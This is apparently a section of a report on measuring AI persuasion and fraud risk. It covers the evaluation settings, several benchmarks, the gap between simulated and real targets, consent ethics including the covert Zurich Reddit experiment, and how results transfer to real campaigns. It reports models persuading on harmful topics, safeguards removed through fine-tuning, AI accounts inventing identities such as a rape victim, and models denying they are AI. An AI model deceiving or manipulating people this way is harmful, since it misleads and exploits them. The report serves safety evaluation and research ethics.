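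OpenAI describes its scores as lower bounds because better instructions or further training could raise them. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but to show that a model is below one, the evaluator also has to estimate how much a determined attacker could raise the score.

### What evaluators need to report

The same model can pose very different risks in different hands, so a score means little without the settings behind it:

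| Choice | Ordinary user | Well-resourced attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Current public release | Whichever version works best, including open models |
| Safeguards | On | Bypassed or removed |
| Instructions | A few plain sentences | The best of many, after trials on similar targets |
| Tools | Whatever the chatbot app offers | Search, plus software that runs many conversations |
| Fine-tuning | None | Training for persuasion, or a second model that picks replies |
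| Reasoning effort | Default setting | Whichever setting works best |

Evaluators should test the conditions in both columns and keep the results separate. A test that turns off the safeguards but uses a single hastily written instruction represents neither kind of user. Vaccaro and colleagues would also consider how well the person knows the model and how often they can use it, since people learn with practice.

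The right-hand column can also apply to closed models. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4o's safeguards. Across five kinds of extreme harm, the share of topics on which the model tried to persuade rose from 48–91% to 93–100%.

Safeguards also affect how a model researches targets. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an agent that searches the web and compiles what it finds. On 55 hand-written tests of how it handles personal data, the released agent followed OpenAI's rules 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without the guardrails. A spear-phishing trial that used only the released agent might therefore underestimate what an attacker could learn about people.

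The report should also include cost. OpenAI judged this agent too slow and expensive for mass persuasion. That judgment is reasonable for a campaign aimed at millions of voters, but the time and expense wouldn't deter a fraudster with a short list of wealthy targets.

### Testing willingness

Kowal and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, built the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation to measure how readily models try to persuade. Its 600 topics are divided equally among harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as abduction for ransom. GPT-4o plays a person who disagrees with a statement, and the tested model is told to change that person's mind. Another copy of GPT-4o then judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

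The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated person gives in. The researchers wanted to avoid relying on simulated beliefs, and they couldn't ethically try to talk real people into terrorism.

In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics, though it always refused direct requests to help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on about 30% of the harmful topics. The researchers told Google about the most extreme cases. They reported that by August, the latest Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics than earlier versions.

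The improvement didn't last. When Kowal and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always declined the clearly harmful topics, on both low and high reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of those topics on the low setting and about 25% on the high setting. Removing two sentences of framing from the instruction lowered Gemini's rate from about 90% to 75%.

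Gemini 3 Pro therefore complied with almost anything in only one setting, though even 25% is far above its rivals' rates. Newer models have replaced all three, and because Gemini's rate changed so much from one release to the next, these results are poor evidence about the successors.

### OpenAI's con-artist games

Before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, it tested models on simulated targets. In MakeMePay, the tested model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100 and was supposed to spend it rationally. In MakeMeSay, the tested model tried to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without GPT-4o realising there was one.

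GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research, the web-searching agent, got a payment in 36% but collected the most money of any model, 21% of the total available. It averaged about $58 per payment, compared with less than $37 for GPT-4.5. Which of the two seems more dangerous therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts victims or losses.

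The results differed again in the codeword game, where GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%. Yet in a third test, human raters found deep research's written arguments more persuasive than a typical human's about 80% to 90% of the time, much like those of OpenAI's other models. The four measures may capture different skills, or the games may mostly measure quirks of GPT-4o.

Neither game had a human con artist for comparison or a human target, so the scores can't show whether 57% is high or how many people would have paid. They could at most rank models. In both system cards, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real influence operations depend on factors such as personalisation, wide distribution and repeated contact.

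### Letting an AI grade manipulation

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) used GPT-4o as both target and judge. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, life planning and emotional support. Thirteen models each held a four-turn conversation in every scenario. The judge rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on fifteen manipulation strategies, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail, and added up the scores.

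DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each averaged more than 30 out of 150 points for manipulation, significantly higher than the other nine models. These four are also among the most capable overall. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with high general ability but a lower manipulation score, so a highly capable model doesn't necessarily score high on manipulation.

The ranking may be informative, but the absolute scores are not. Every model received instructions with a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. The judge had instructions to look for as many strategies as possible and not to give zeros lightly, so a model could get points for one unnecessary expression of sympathy.

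More worryingly, when Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for pretending to be neutral rose, even though its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell as expected. The judge may have mistaken real neutrality for pretense.

The benchmark also reports a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation scores and how well the simulated user resisted. This is weak evidence that the strategies work, because the same judge gave both scores and the simulated user was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targeted its weaknesses.

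### How well AI judges agree with people

Yue and colleagues had people rate 1,680 of the conversations. After adjusting for how harshly each rater scored, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones was 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about 21% of the variation in the human scores, though Yue and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence that the judge is reliable. Some of the remaining variation comes from disagreement among the raters, whose raw totals ranged from 0 to 120.

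The judge in the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation had an easier task, because it only had to decide whether a message was an attempt to persuade. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.66. On the clearly harmful topics, where accuracy matters most, agreement was 77% and kappa was 0.55.

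Kowal and colleagues also tested finer scales by telling GPT-4o to write at a specified intensity of persuasion and asking the judge to identify that intensity. The judge was right 86% of the time on the coarsest scale but only 2% of the time on a 100-point scale, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o may have caused some of the errors by missing the specified intensity, but the result is a reason to distrust small differences on CogManip's fifteen 0–10 scales.

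Changing the judge can also change the result. Five judges read the same GPT-4o conversations about harmful topics, with Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the target, and found persuasion attempts in 57% to 74% of them. That 17-point spread matters little when comparing 90% with almost zero, but a change of judge between two releases could by itself produce a rise from 60% to 70%.

### Whether simulated people yield as real people do

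Three comparisons with real people suggest that artificial targets can be wrong in either direction:

| Measure | Artificial target | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| o3 wins a persuasion game | 6% | 51% |
| Human persuaders win the same game | 29% | 34% |
| Forum replies that change the poster's mind | 32.5% to 79.6%, depending on the model | 50% |
| User pushes back after the AI disagrees | 27.1% | 20.5% |
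| User pushes back after the AI agrees | 27.1% | 8.2% |

The game comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. Revealing two particular facts wins the target over, but revealing everything pushes the target towards a different proposal. In the version shown in the table, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants.

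OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, and far worse than people, at persuading a scripted bot that followed only its assigned preferences. The bot never volunteered information, and o3 tended to state many facts without asking enough questions. The model won about half its games when people played the target with assigned preferences, and 43% when people acted on their own views. Its lead over human persuaders wasn't significant in either case, but an evaluator who tested o3 only against the bot would have concluded that it was harmless.

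Human targets made mistakes, but they also often told the persuader what they wanted and accepted the persuader's choice when they lost nothing by doing so. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2% of the games in which o3 faced role-playing people and was not given their preferences. These figures come from small samples, partly because the researchers excluded many games in which the target's first choice didn't match the assigned preferences.

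A language model is a less rigid target than a script, but it may not respond to arguments as a person would. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a forum where people post opinions and publicly mark replies that changed their minds. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post, and asked eight models to respond as the original poster. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these errors may come from the forum data, since posters may not have read every reply.

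The models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 would have accepted about a third of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about four fifths, so the choice of simulated target could more than double a measured success rate. Using several models wouldn't necessarily fix this, because their judgments matched each other's more than they matched people's. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which is a serious flaw when simulating romance scam victims.

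Simulated users may also draw on knowledge that real users would lack. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real users' replies to ChatGPT with replies that models wrote in their place. Real users objected more often when the AI had disagreed with them. The main simulator, a GPT model, objected equally often whether or not the AI had disagreed, and its objections depended mostly on whether the AI was right. A model checked 20 conversations and found that the simulator had corrected its own character's claim in 10 of them, which no real user did.

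A simulated fraud victim that checks facts could resist lies that real people believe. Simulators also rarely leave a conversation, so they can't replace volunteers in trials that measure how many people keep talking to a stranger. Other simulators responded to disagreement more like real users, although two Claude models objected more than twice as often overall as people did. Showing the GPT simulator examples of real replies didn't help. Evaluators therefore have to check each simulator against human data for the task they are testing.

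### Whether attempts predict success

A model that always refuses can't persuade anyone, so a low attempt rate is good evidence that ordinary users would get little help with persuasion, at least for the instructions tested. A high attempt rate is much weaker evidence that a model is persuasive. In the experiments that compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds, followed by GPT-5 and then Gemini 3. The three companies ranked in nearly the reverse order for willingness to persuade on extreme topics. The topics and some of the models differed between the two comparisons, but these results don't suggest that the most willing model is the most persuasive.

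In Google DeepMind's small trial, Gemini 3 Pro had higher average odds of changing beliefs than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues disagree with the company's reading of this result, arguing that the most likely explanation is a real increase in efficacy that the trial was too small to confirm. The trial's wide intervals are consistent with an increase but also with no change, and in the later, larger study, telling Gemini to manipulate had little effect on most outcomes.

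Willingness and efficacy therefore need separate tests. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without making it more convincing, and a model that argues better may still refuse the same requests.

### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past human trials to predict the uplift ratio U for a new model. Each model that has been through a trial supplies one data point, consisting of its measured U and its scores on *n* benchmarks. A regression then finds the weights that best fit:

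U ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + … + βₙ × benchmarkₙ

Suppose ten models have been through the same phishing trial, with scores from 30 to 66 on a single benchmark, and the best-fit line is U = 0.5 + 0.03 × score. A new model scores 70, so its predicted U is 2.6. If the ten results typically fall 0.4 from the line, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.7. With an alert threshold of 3, the predicted U is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Vaccaro and colleagues would run a human trial when the predicted U itself crosses the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is a better trigger for a safety decision.

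The main obstacle is a lack of data. The published tests that Vaccaro and colleagues list give only nine values of U, none for persuasion or fraud. Those values aren't interchangeable, since Claude Opus 4 has a U of 2.5 on one biological task and 1.8 on another. A useful regression would need perhaps ten or more models for each benchmark it includes, all tested on the same task with the same baseline and similar elicitation. Several versions of one model would add less information than the same number of unrelated models.

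The right benchmarks are also unknown. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest biology exams for biological risk and tests of coding and hacking for cyber risk, but nothing for persuasion. General ability is unlikely to be enough. For example, a forecast based on size would have missed the difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o in the levers study. The number of checkable claims a model makes per conversation is a more promising predictor, because it tracked persuasion closely and software can count it. The levers study tested enough models to try this for political opinion, but there is no comparable dataset for fraud.

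### Cheap tests for every model, human trials when they move

For each new version, the evaluator can first test the model's willingness with safeguards on, using several instructions and reasoning settings. A second set of tests should use the attacker's settings against simulated targets, with refusals removed as far as possible. The targets and judge have to stay the same between releases. If either changes, the evaluator should rerun the previous model, because otherwise the change could be mistaken for a new capability. People should also check a sample of the judge's labels.

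A human trial should follow a large change in any of these results, a forecast whose upper end crosses the alert threshold, or a new ability that the tests without human subjects don't cover, such as a realistic voice. If only the model's willingness to help rises sharply, the first step should be to fix the safeguards.

Suppose that 4 of 20 releases bring a real increase in uplift, and that tests without human subjects flag 70% of those and 20% of the rest. If the developer ran human trials only on flagged releases, it would run about six instead of twenty but miss about one real increase. Nobody knows the true rates for persuasion or fraud, and the scripted bot's failure to reveal what o3 could do shows that a test without human subjects can badly underestimate a model.

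The developer should therefore also run human trials on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, even if results from the tests without human subjects haven't changed. Including an older model in each trial would show how much uplift has grown, and each result would add a data point to the regression. For topics too dangerous to test on people, the closest substitute is to combine the model's willingness to persuade on the dangerous topic with its efficacy on a harmless one. This relies on the untested assumption that the model is about equally persuasive on both.

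## Consent, deception and the protection of participants

People who know that researchers are testing their gullibility are likely to be more careful than usual, so a fully disclosed trial may understate what a scammer could do. But if researchers don't tell people about the test, those people haven't agreed to take part in it, and being fooled may humiliate them or leave them with a false belief.

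Informed consent means that people know what a study involves and what risks it carries before they agree to it. Researchers often obtain less than this. They may withhold a fact, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they asked participants to consent to a conversation without telling them whether their partner was a person or an AI. They may describe a study of fake news as a study of news consumption. In authorised deception, participants agree to take part knowing that the researchers can't reveal everything in advance. Under a waiver, an ethics board allows the study to go ahead without participants' consent. In a debriefing afterwards, researchers reveal what they hid.

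In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would accept a study without consent only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth having. She would also require the researchers to tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, whoever is responsible for that community must agree to it first.

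### Four designs that avoid a full waiver

The safest design is a disclosed survey, though it can't measure real behaviour. Francia and colleagues told workers on a consent page that the phishing emails they would rate were fictional and written by AI. The survey software sent the workers' names and job details, along with a coworker's first name, to OpenAI. The researchers judged debriefing unnecessary and plan to delete the identifiable records by May 2028.

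Researchers can measure real clicks by describing a study only partially when they recruit people. Heiding and colleagues told the volunteers in their 2024 trial to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks. They also collected public information about the volunteers' interests and colleagues, in addition to what the volunteers supplied at sign-up. The researchers fully debriefed the volunteers at the end. The partial description may have raised the click rate, and it kept volunteers from considering beforehand whether they minded researchers trying to fool them.

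In a trial run as security training, the employer gives permission instead of the recipients. Czybik and colleagues coordinated theirs with the German university's administration, security team and data protection office. The staff received a general warning but had not volunteered, and the researchers built profiles of many of them from public web pages. The researchers processed those profiles on their own hardware, which gave the staff more privacy but meant using weaker models. Trials like this reach people who would never sign up for a study, but employees can't easily refuse, and a click could count against them if managers see individual results. The published results are click rates for groups, but an ethics board should also find out who inside the organisation can see results linked to names.

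The last design gives participants a realistic decision about something invented. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so their Google DeepMind study used invented products and campaign groups. Participants in the finance and health experiments agreed to test what they were told was a new AI platform, and the researchers recorded their conversations and decisions. The debriefing included a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. The quiz is a good way to check that people have understood the debriefing. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), another study of AI with a hidden incentive, also used only mild scenarios and let participants ask questions afterwards.

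When a trial uses invented products, participants can't lose anything that matters to them. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so an ethical trial can't directly observe that harm.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Neither the members nor the moderators knew about the experiment, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments.

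The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies and another model chose one. A researcher read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

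That check let through many comments with invented biographies. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label them and found first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession or a life experience, in 657 of 1,532 comments (43%). According to iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the AI models that Reddit users had given informed consent.

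Accounts differ on what the university's ethics committee approved. The draft says only that the committee approved the study. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says the committee saw the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies and called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules. The researchers broke the rules and told nobody on the forum until the experiment was over. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, say the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones during the experiment. The committee couldn't enforce its advice because its decisions are "not legally binding", as the university said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers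 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and made formal legal demands.

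The researchers first defended the experiment, then apologised and decided not to publish it. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It also said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. This account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. The Zurich data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case.

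The draft had already circulated, so its results are public:

| Kind of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on winning replies | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The evidence for the AI's large lead over humans is weaker than it looks. The human figure covers ordinary comments, whose writers may have made little effort, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because those posts later disappeared from the forum.

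The study randomised only the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply, and that comparison shows no detectable benefit from profiling. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +9 points if the groups were about equal in size. The draft doesn't compare replies with and without an invented identity, so it can't show how many deltas came from false life stories rather than good arguments.

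### The case for and against covert studies

The researchers argued that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had a point about realism, because paid participants know they are being watched, whereas the forum's members were defending opinions they had chosen to post. The members had also asked for counterarguments, so the AI wasn't forcing a debate on anyone. According to the draft, no user ever suggested that AI might have written the comments. This is useful for platforms to know, and researchers couldn't have learned it if they had told people to expect AI.

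The claim that the risks were minimal is much weaker. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably meant the experiment could not be called low-risk, although she admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. A person who confides in a supposed survivor of abuse is deceived about something far more important than who wrote an argument. The experiment may also have harmed members who never received an AI reply. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, questioned whether they would still trust that they were talking to people.

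There were also ways to learn about AI persuasion without a covert study. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without posting anything, and the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested hidden persuasion on people who had consented to a study in which they might be exposed to persuasive information. It also used automatic alerts so that the researchers could respond to unsafe conversations.

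Neither alternative reproduces an argument with a stranger on Reddit. But with the moderators' permission, researchers could have announced that some comments over the next few months would come from AI, and let members opt out. The announcement would have made people warier and probably lowered the success rate. That would have been acceptable, since the German university trial still measured a clear effect after warning the university's staff.

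In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias condemn the Zurich experiment but defend experiments that are open about what they do. On that view, hiding which comments came from AI could be acceptable if the community agreed to it, but posing as rape survivors and secretly profiling members would not be.

### People who never signed up

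A participant's consent doesn't cover the colleague whose name appears in a tailored email. Francia and colleagues asked participants only for colleagues' first names, treated these as other people's personal data, and kept all the emails inside the survey. They still saw a risk that participants would discuss the emails at work and cause confusion, or later remember a fictional message as real.

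Impersonating a real colleague in a test email is riskier when the email goes to a real inbox, because the recipient might act on the message or blame the colleague. Researchers can invent a colleague instead, but this may remove the detail that makes the email convincing. In a trial run by an employer, they could first ask the colleagues they plan to impersonate for permission, as long as those colleagues don't receive test emails themselves.

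A persuasion trial can also affect bystanders if participants pass on what the AI told them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants to write mock social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them, so nobody had to publish a conspiracy theory.

### Vulnerable participants and emotional attachment

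Francia and colleagues excluded vulnerable groups, and Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress before their seven-day trial. Scam workers look for vulnerable people. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they choose targets who seem lonely, eager to connect and not very sceptical. Trials that exclude such people probably underestimate the danger to them, but including them could cause the harm the researchers are trying to prevent.

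A sensible compromise is to test a design on less vulnerable adults first, then recruit through organisations that know the people at risk and can support them. The phishing trial with older Californians recruited through local organisations and protected participants by explaining the study as soon as they clicked, but it therefore couldn't measure whether they would have gone on to disclose information.

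Participants in long trials may also become attached to the AI. In the seven-day trial, one participant called talking to it "almost addictive", and another said after the debriefing, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The ethics board approved the deception partly because it judged the risks to be no greater than those of everyday online messaging. That seems to understate the risks, because few everyday contacts follow a plan taken from a scammer's playbook.

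Gressel and colleagues limited the trial to a week partly to reduce attachment. Software monitored the messages for signs of distress, and staff reviewed the chats twice a day. After a serious incident, the researchers would have ended the conversation and referred the participant for counselling, but they recorded no distress events. Monitoring the chats can't detect grief that begins when a participant learns the truth, so a longer trial should include a call from a real person some weeks after the debriefing. People who withdraw early need the debriefing too, because without it they may go on believing that the friend was real.

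### When a correction may not be enough

Costello and colleagues tested whether a debriefing can undo a false belief. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued that it was true. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. A second AI conversation then rebutted the false claims from the first, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it started.

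This is encouraging, but the researchers measured belief immediately after the correction, and some of the original effect could return later. Some participants may also still have believed the theory more than they did before the study, even though average belief fell below its starting point. The first conversation also increased belief in other conspiracy theories, which the correction did not specifically address.

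More of the effect remained after debriefing in the levers study, where part of the change in political opinions was still there a month later. A lasting change of opinion about policy isn't necessarily harmful, but a lasting belief in a fake cure could be. Researchers who teach participants something false should therefore measure the belief again weeks later and offer another correction to anyone who still holds it.

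### Publishing methods that criminals could use

A paper that explains how a trial worked may also help someone run the scam. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code, the scam playbook and the interview transcripts, and offered the code only to verified researchers under ethical review. They published the synthetic conversations and the code for testing filters, which are more useful for defence. In August 2025 they told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google what they had found, including that models would deny being an AI when instructed to.

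Francia and colleagues withheld participants' data and the original emails but published their prompt with blanks in place of personal details. They say they don't release ready-to-use prompts, yet filling in a few blanks takes little skill. The prompt probably adds little to what criminals can already do, but it is the part of the paper that would help them most.

When researchers withhold material, outsiders can't check how well the researchers elicited the model's ability. Controlled access solves much of this problem. Concern about misuse doesn't justify withholding results. For example, Gressel and colleagues could have published the number of people who installed each app without helping scammers.

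### What an ethics board should check

Hurst's conditions are a good test for any study that asks for a waiver. For trials of AI persuasion or fraud, the cases above suggest some further questions:

- Which facts do the researchers need to hide, and which lies do they need to tell? The board should reject any deception that the research question doesn't require.
- Have participants at least agreed to be in a study and to the possibility of deception?
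- Whose personal data will the researchers collect, including data about people who aren't taking part? Which companies will receive it, and when will the researchers delete it?
- Can employees, patients or members of a community refuse without consequences?
- Who might react worse than the average participant, who will notice, and what will make the researchers stop?
- Will everyone receive the debriefing, including people who withdraw? Will the researchers check later that it worked?
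- Which materials will the researchers publish, and who will decide on requests for the rest?
- Do the researchers have to return to the board if they change the messages, the model or the institution responsible, and can the board stop the study if they don't?

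## Judging whether results carry over to real campaigns

Measures that protect participants also make a trial less like a real campaign. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, for example, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to donate to invented civic groups and barred them from leaving the browser window to stop them from looking the groups up, which a wary donor would normally do first.

A gap like this changes the uplift ratio only if it affects the model and the baseline differently. Suppose that in a trial without a mail filter, novices get a 4% click rate alone and 10% with a model. A filter that stopped half of each group's emails would cut the rates to 2% and 5%. The ratio would still be 2.5, but the difference would fall from 6 percentage points to 3, so the model would add half as many victims. If the filter stopped half of the novices' own emails and none of the model's, the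 ratio would double to 5.

### Eight gaps and the direction of each

| Gap | Likely error in measured uplift | How a study could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers pay for attention | Too high, especially for long conversations | Pay people the same if they leave at once, and count everyone invited |
| Participants are crowd workers | Unclear, but probably too low for isolated or confused targets | Repeat the trial with people recruited through adverts or local organisations |
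| Little is at stake | Difference too high, ratio possibly too low | Randomly vary the sum at risk |
| Contact is short | Too low for scams that build trust, too high for lasting changes of opinion | Randomly vary the number of days, and follow up months later |
| Text only | Too low for attackers who can fake a voice, too high for AI's lead over human persuaders | Run the same conversation by text and by voice |
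| No mail filters or bank checks | Either | Leave the defences on for a random half |
| No rival messages | Too high | Let some participants hear the other side afterwards |
| Researchers are not criminals | Usually too low | Use real scam messages as the baseline and fraud investigators as the attackers |

The choice of participants matters in fraud trials because some age groups lose more than others. Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That is more than a third of all reported losses, so a trial with few older participants provides little evidence about the group that loses most.

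Low stakes can make a model's uplift look too large when it is measured as a difference in compliance rates and too small when it is measured as a ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people comply with a generic request and 35% with a model's when a dollar is at risk. When their savings are at risk, people look more carefully, and the rates fall to 0.2% and 1%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 0.8, but the ratio rises from 1.75 to 5 because people who look carefully reject the generic request more often than the model's. The ratio could also fall if they saw through both requests.

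Text trials also deprive professional canvassers of their voice and presence, which makes AI's lead over them look larger than it might be in person. But these trials don't measure the effect of cloned voices, which criminals can use. The DeepMind trial also covered only one-to-one conversations, so it missed any effect on friends if participants might repeat an argument to them.

Rival messages matter more in politics than in fraud. If one party's chatbot moves 5% of voters and the other party's moves 4% back, the net change is one percentage point, although a trial of either chatbot alone would show a large effect. A fraud victim may hear no opposing argument unless a bank or a relative steps in. But scammers compete with each other, because someone who loses their savings to one can't lose them again to another. If a model helps its user take victims from other scammers, it adds less harm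 than its success rate suggests.

Unlike criminals, researchers usually can't threaten anyone, exploit stolen records or keep going after a target shows distress. But they tend to know more about language models than a novice fraudster, and some spend weeks building software. A trial that gives novices a finished tool can therefore overestimate what novices would manage on their own.

### How many people engage

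Paid attention deserves the most weight in persuasion trials, because it hides most of the chain that leads to harm:

people harmed = people reached × share who engage × share who comply

A trial that pays everyone to take part sets the middle term close to 100% and measures only the last one. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises research on the subject for this reason. Two invented scams show how misleading the last term can be on its own:

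| | Reached | Engage | Comply | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scam, no model | 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Small scam, with model | 10,000 | 1% | 15% | 15 |
| Mass scam, no model | 10 million | 1% | 5% | 5,000 |
| Mass scam, with model | 10 million | 1% | 5.5% | 5,500 |

When the model triples compliance in the small scam, it adds 10 victims, but raising compliance by only a tenth in the mass scam adds 500. Lower engagement can also offset higher compliance. For example, a pushier model might triple compliance among those who stay but drive away two thirds of the people who would have engaged, leaving the number of victims unchanged.

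*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* measured both engagement and persuasion in one trial, with 3,160 registered voters from three US states. The chatbot that covertly argued about universal basic income did so only when the subject fit naturally into a conversation, which was rare. After five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page. Even then, 40% of its users never encountered the subject.

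On a yes-or-no version of the question, the hidden campaign shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. An evaluator who ran only the open conversation would have badly overestimated the hidden campaign's effect.

Low exposure explains only part of that gap. The researchers estimate that the hidden campaign moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations on their main scale, which is twice the average for the whole group but about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open ones. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not change any more than the others'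 did.

A tiny effect on every user can outweigh a large effect on a few. If we take the two estimates at face value, hidden persuasion would gain a company as many supporters as openly discussing the policy with 5% of its users. Reaching that 5% may be hard, since Anthropic found that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

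The trial's results could be too high or too low for a real campaign. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could train the model to persuade. Even with this milder change, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. Because they were paid to take part, it is impossible to tell how many would really have left.

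A scammer faces a different bottleneck. They can raise any subject they like, but a stranger has to reply first.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Estimates of the cost per persuaded voter account for both reach and persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and by about 5 points a month later. They then estimated the cost of getting voters to talk to the chatbot, partly by buying adverts on Meta's platforms. Each conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68. With 5 lasting converts per 100 conversations, that comes to $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with an estimated $100 for online video adverts.

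These figures don't show that chatbots are cheaper, because they rest on opposite assumptions about the two methods. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real advertising. The median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, but let the chatbot keep its entire effect. They acknowledge that this may flatter the chatbot. Other assumptions give very different prices:

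| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video adverts | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for video, 100% for chatbot (published estimate) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for video, 100% for chatbot | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | about $340–530 |

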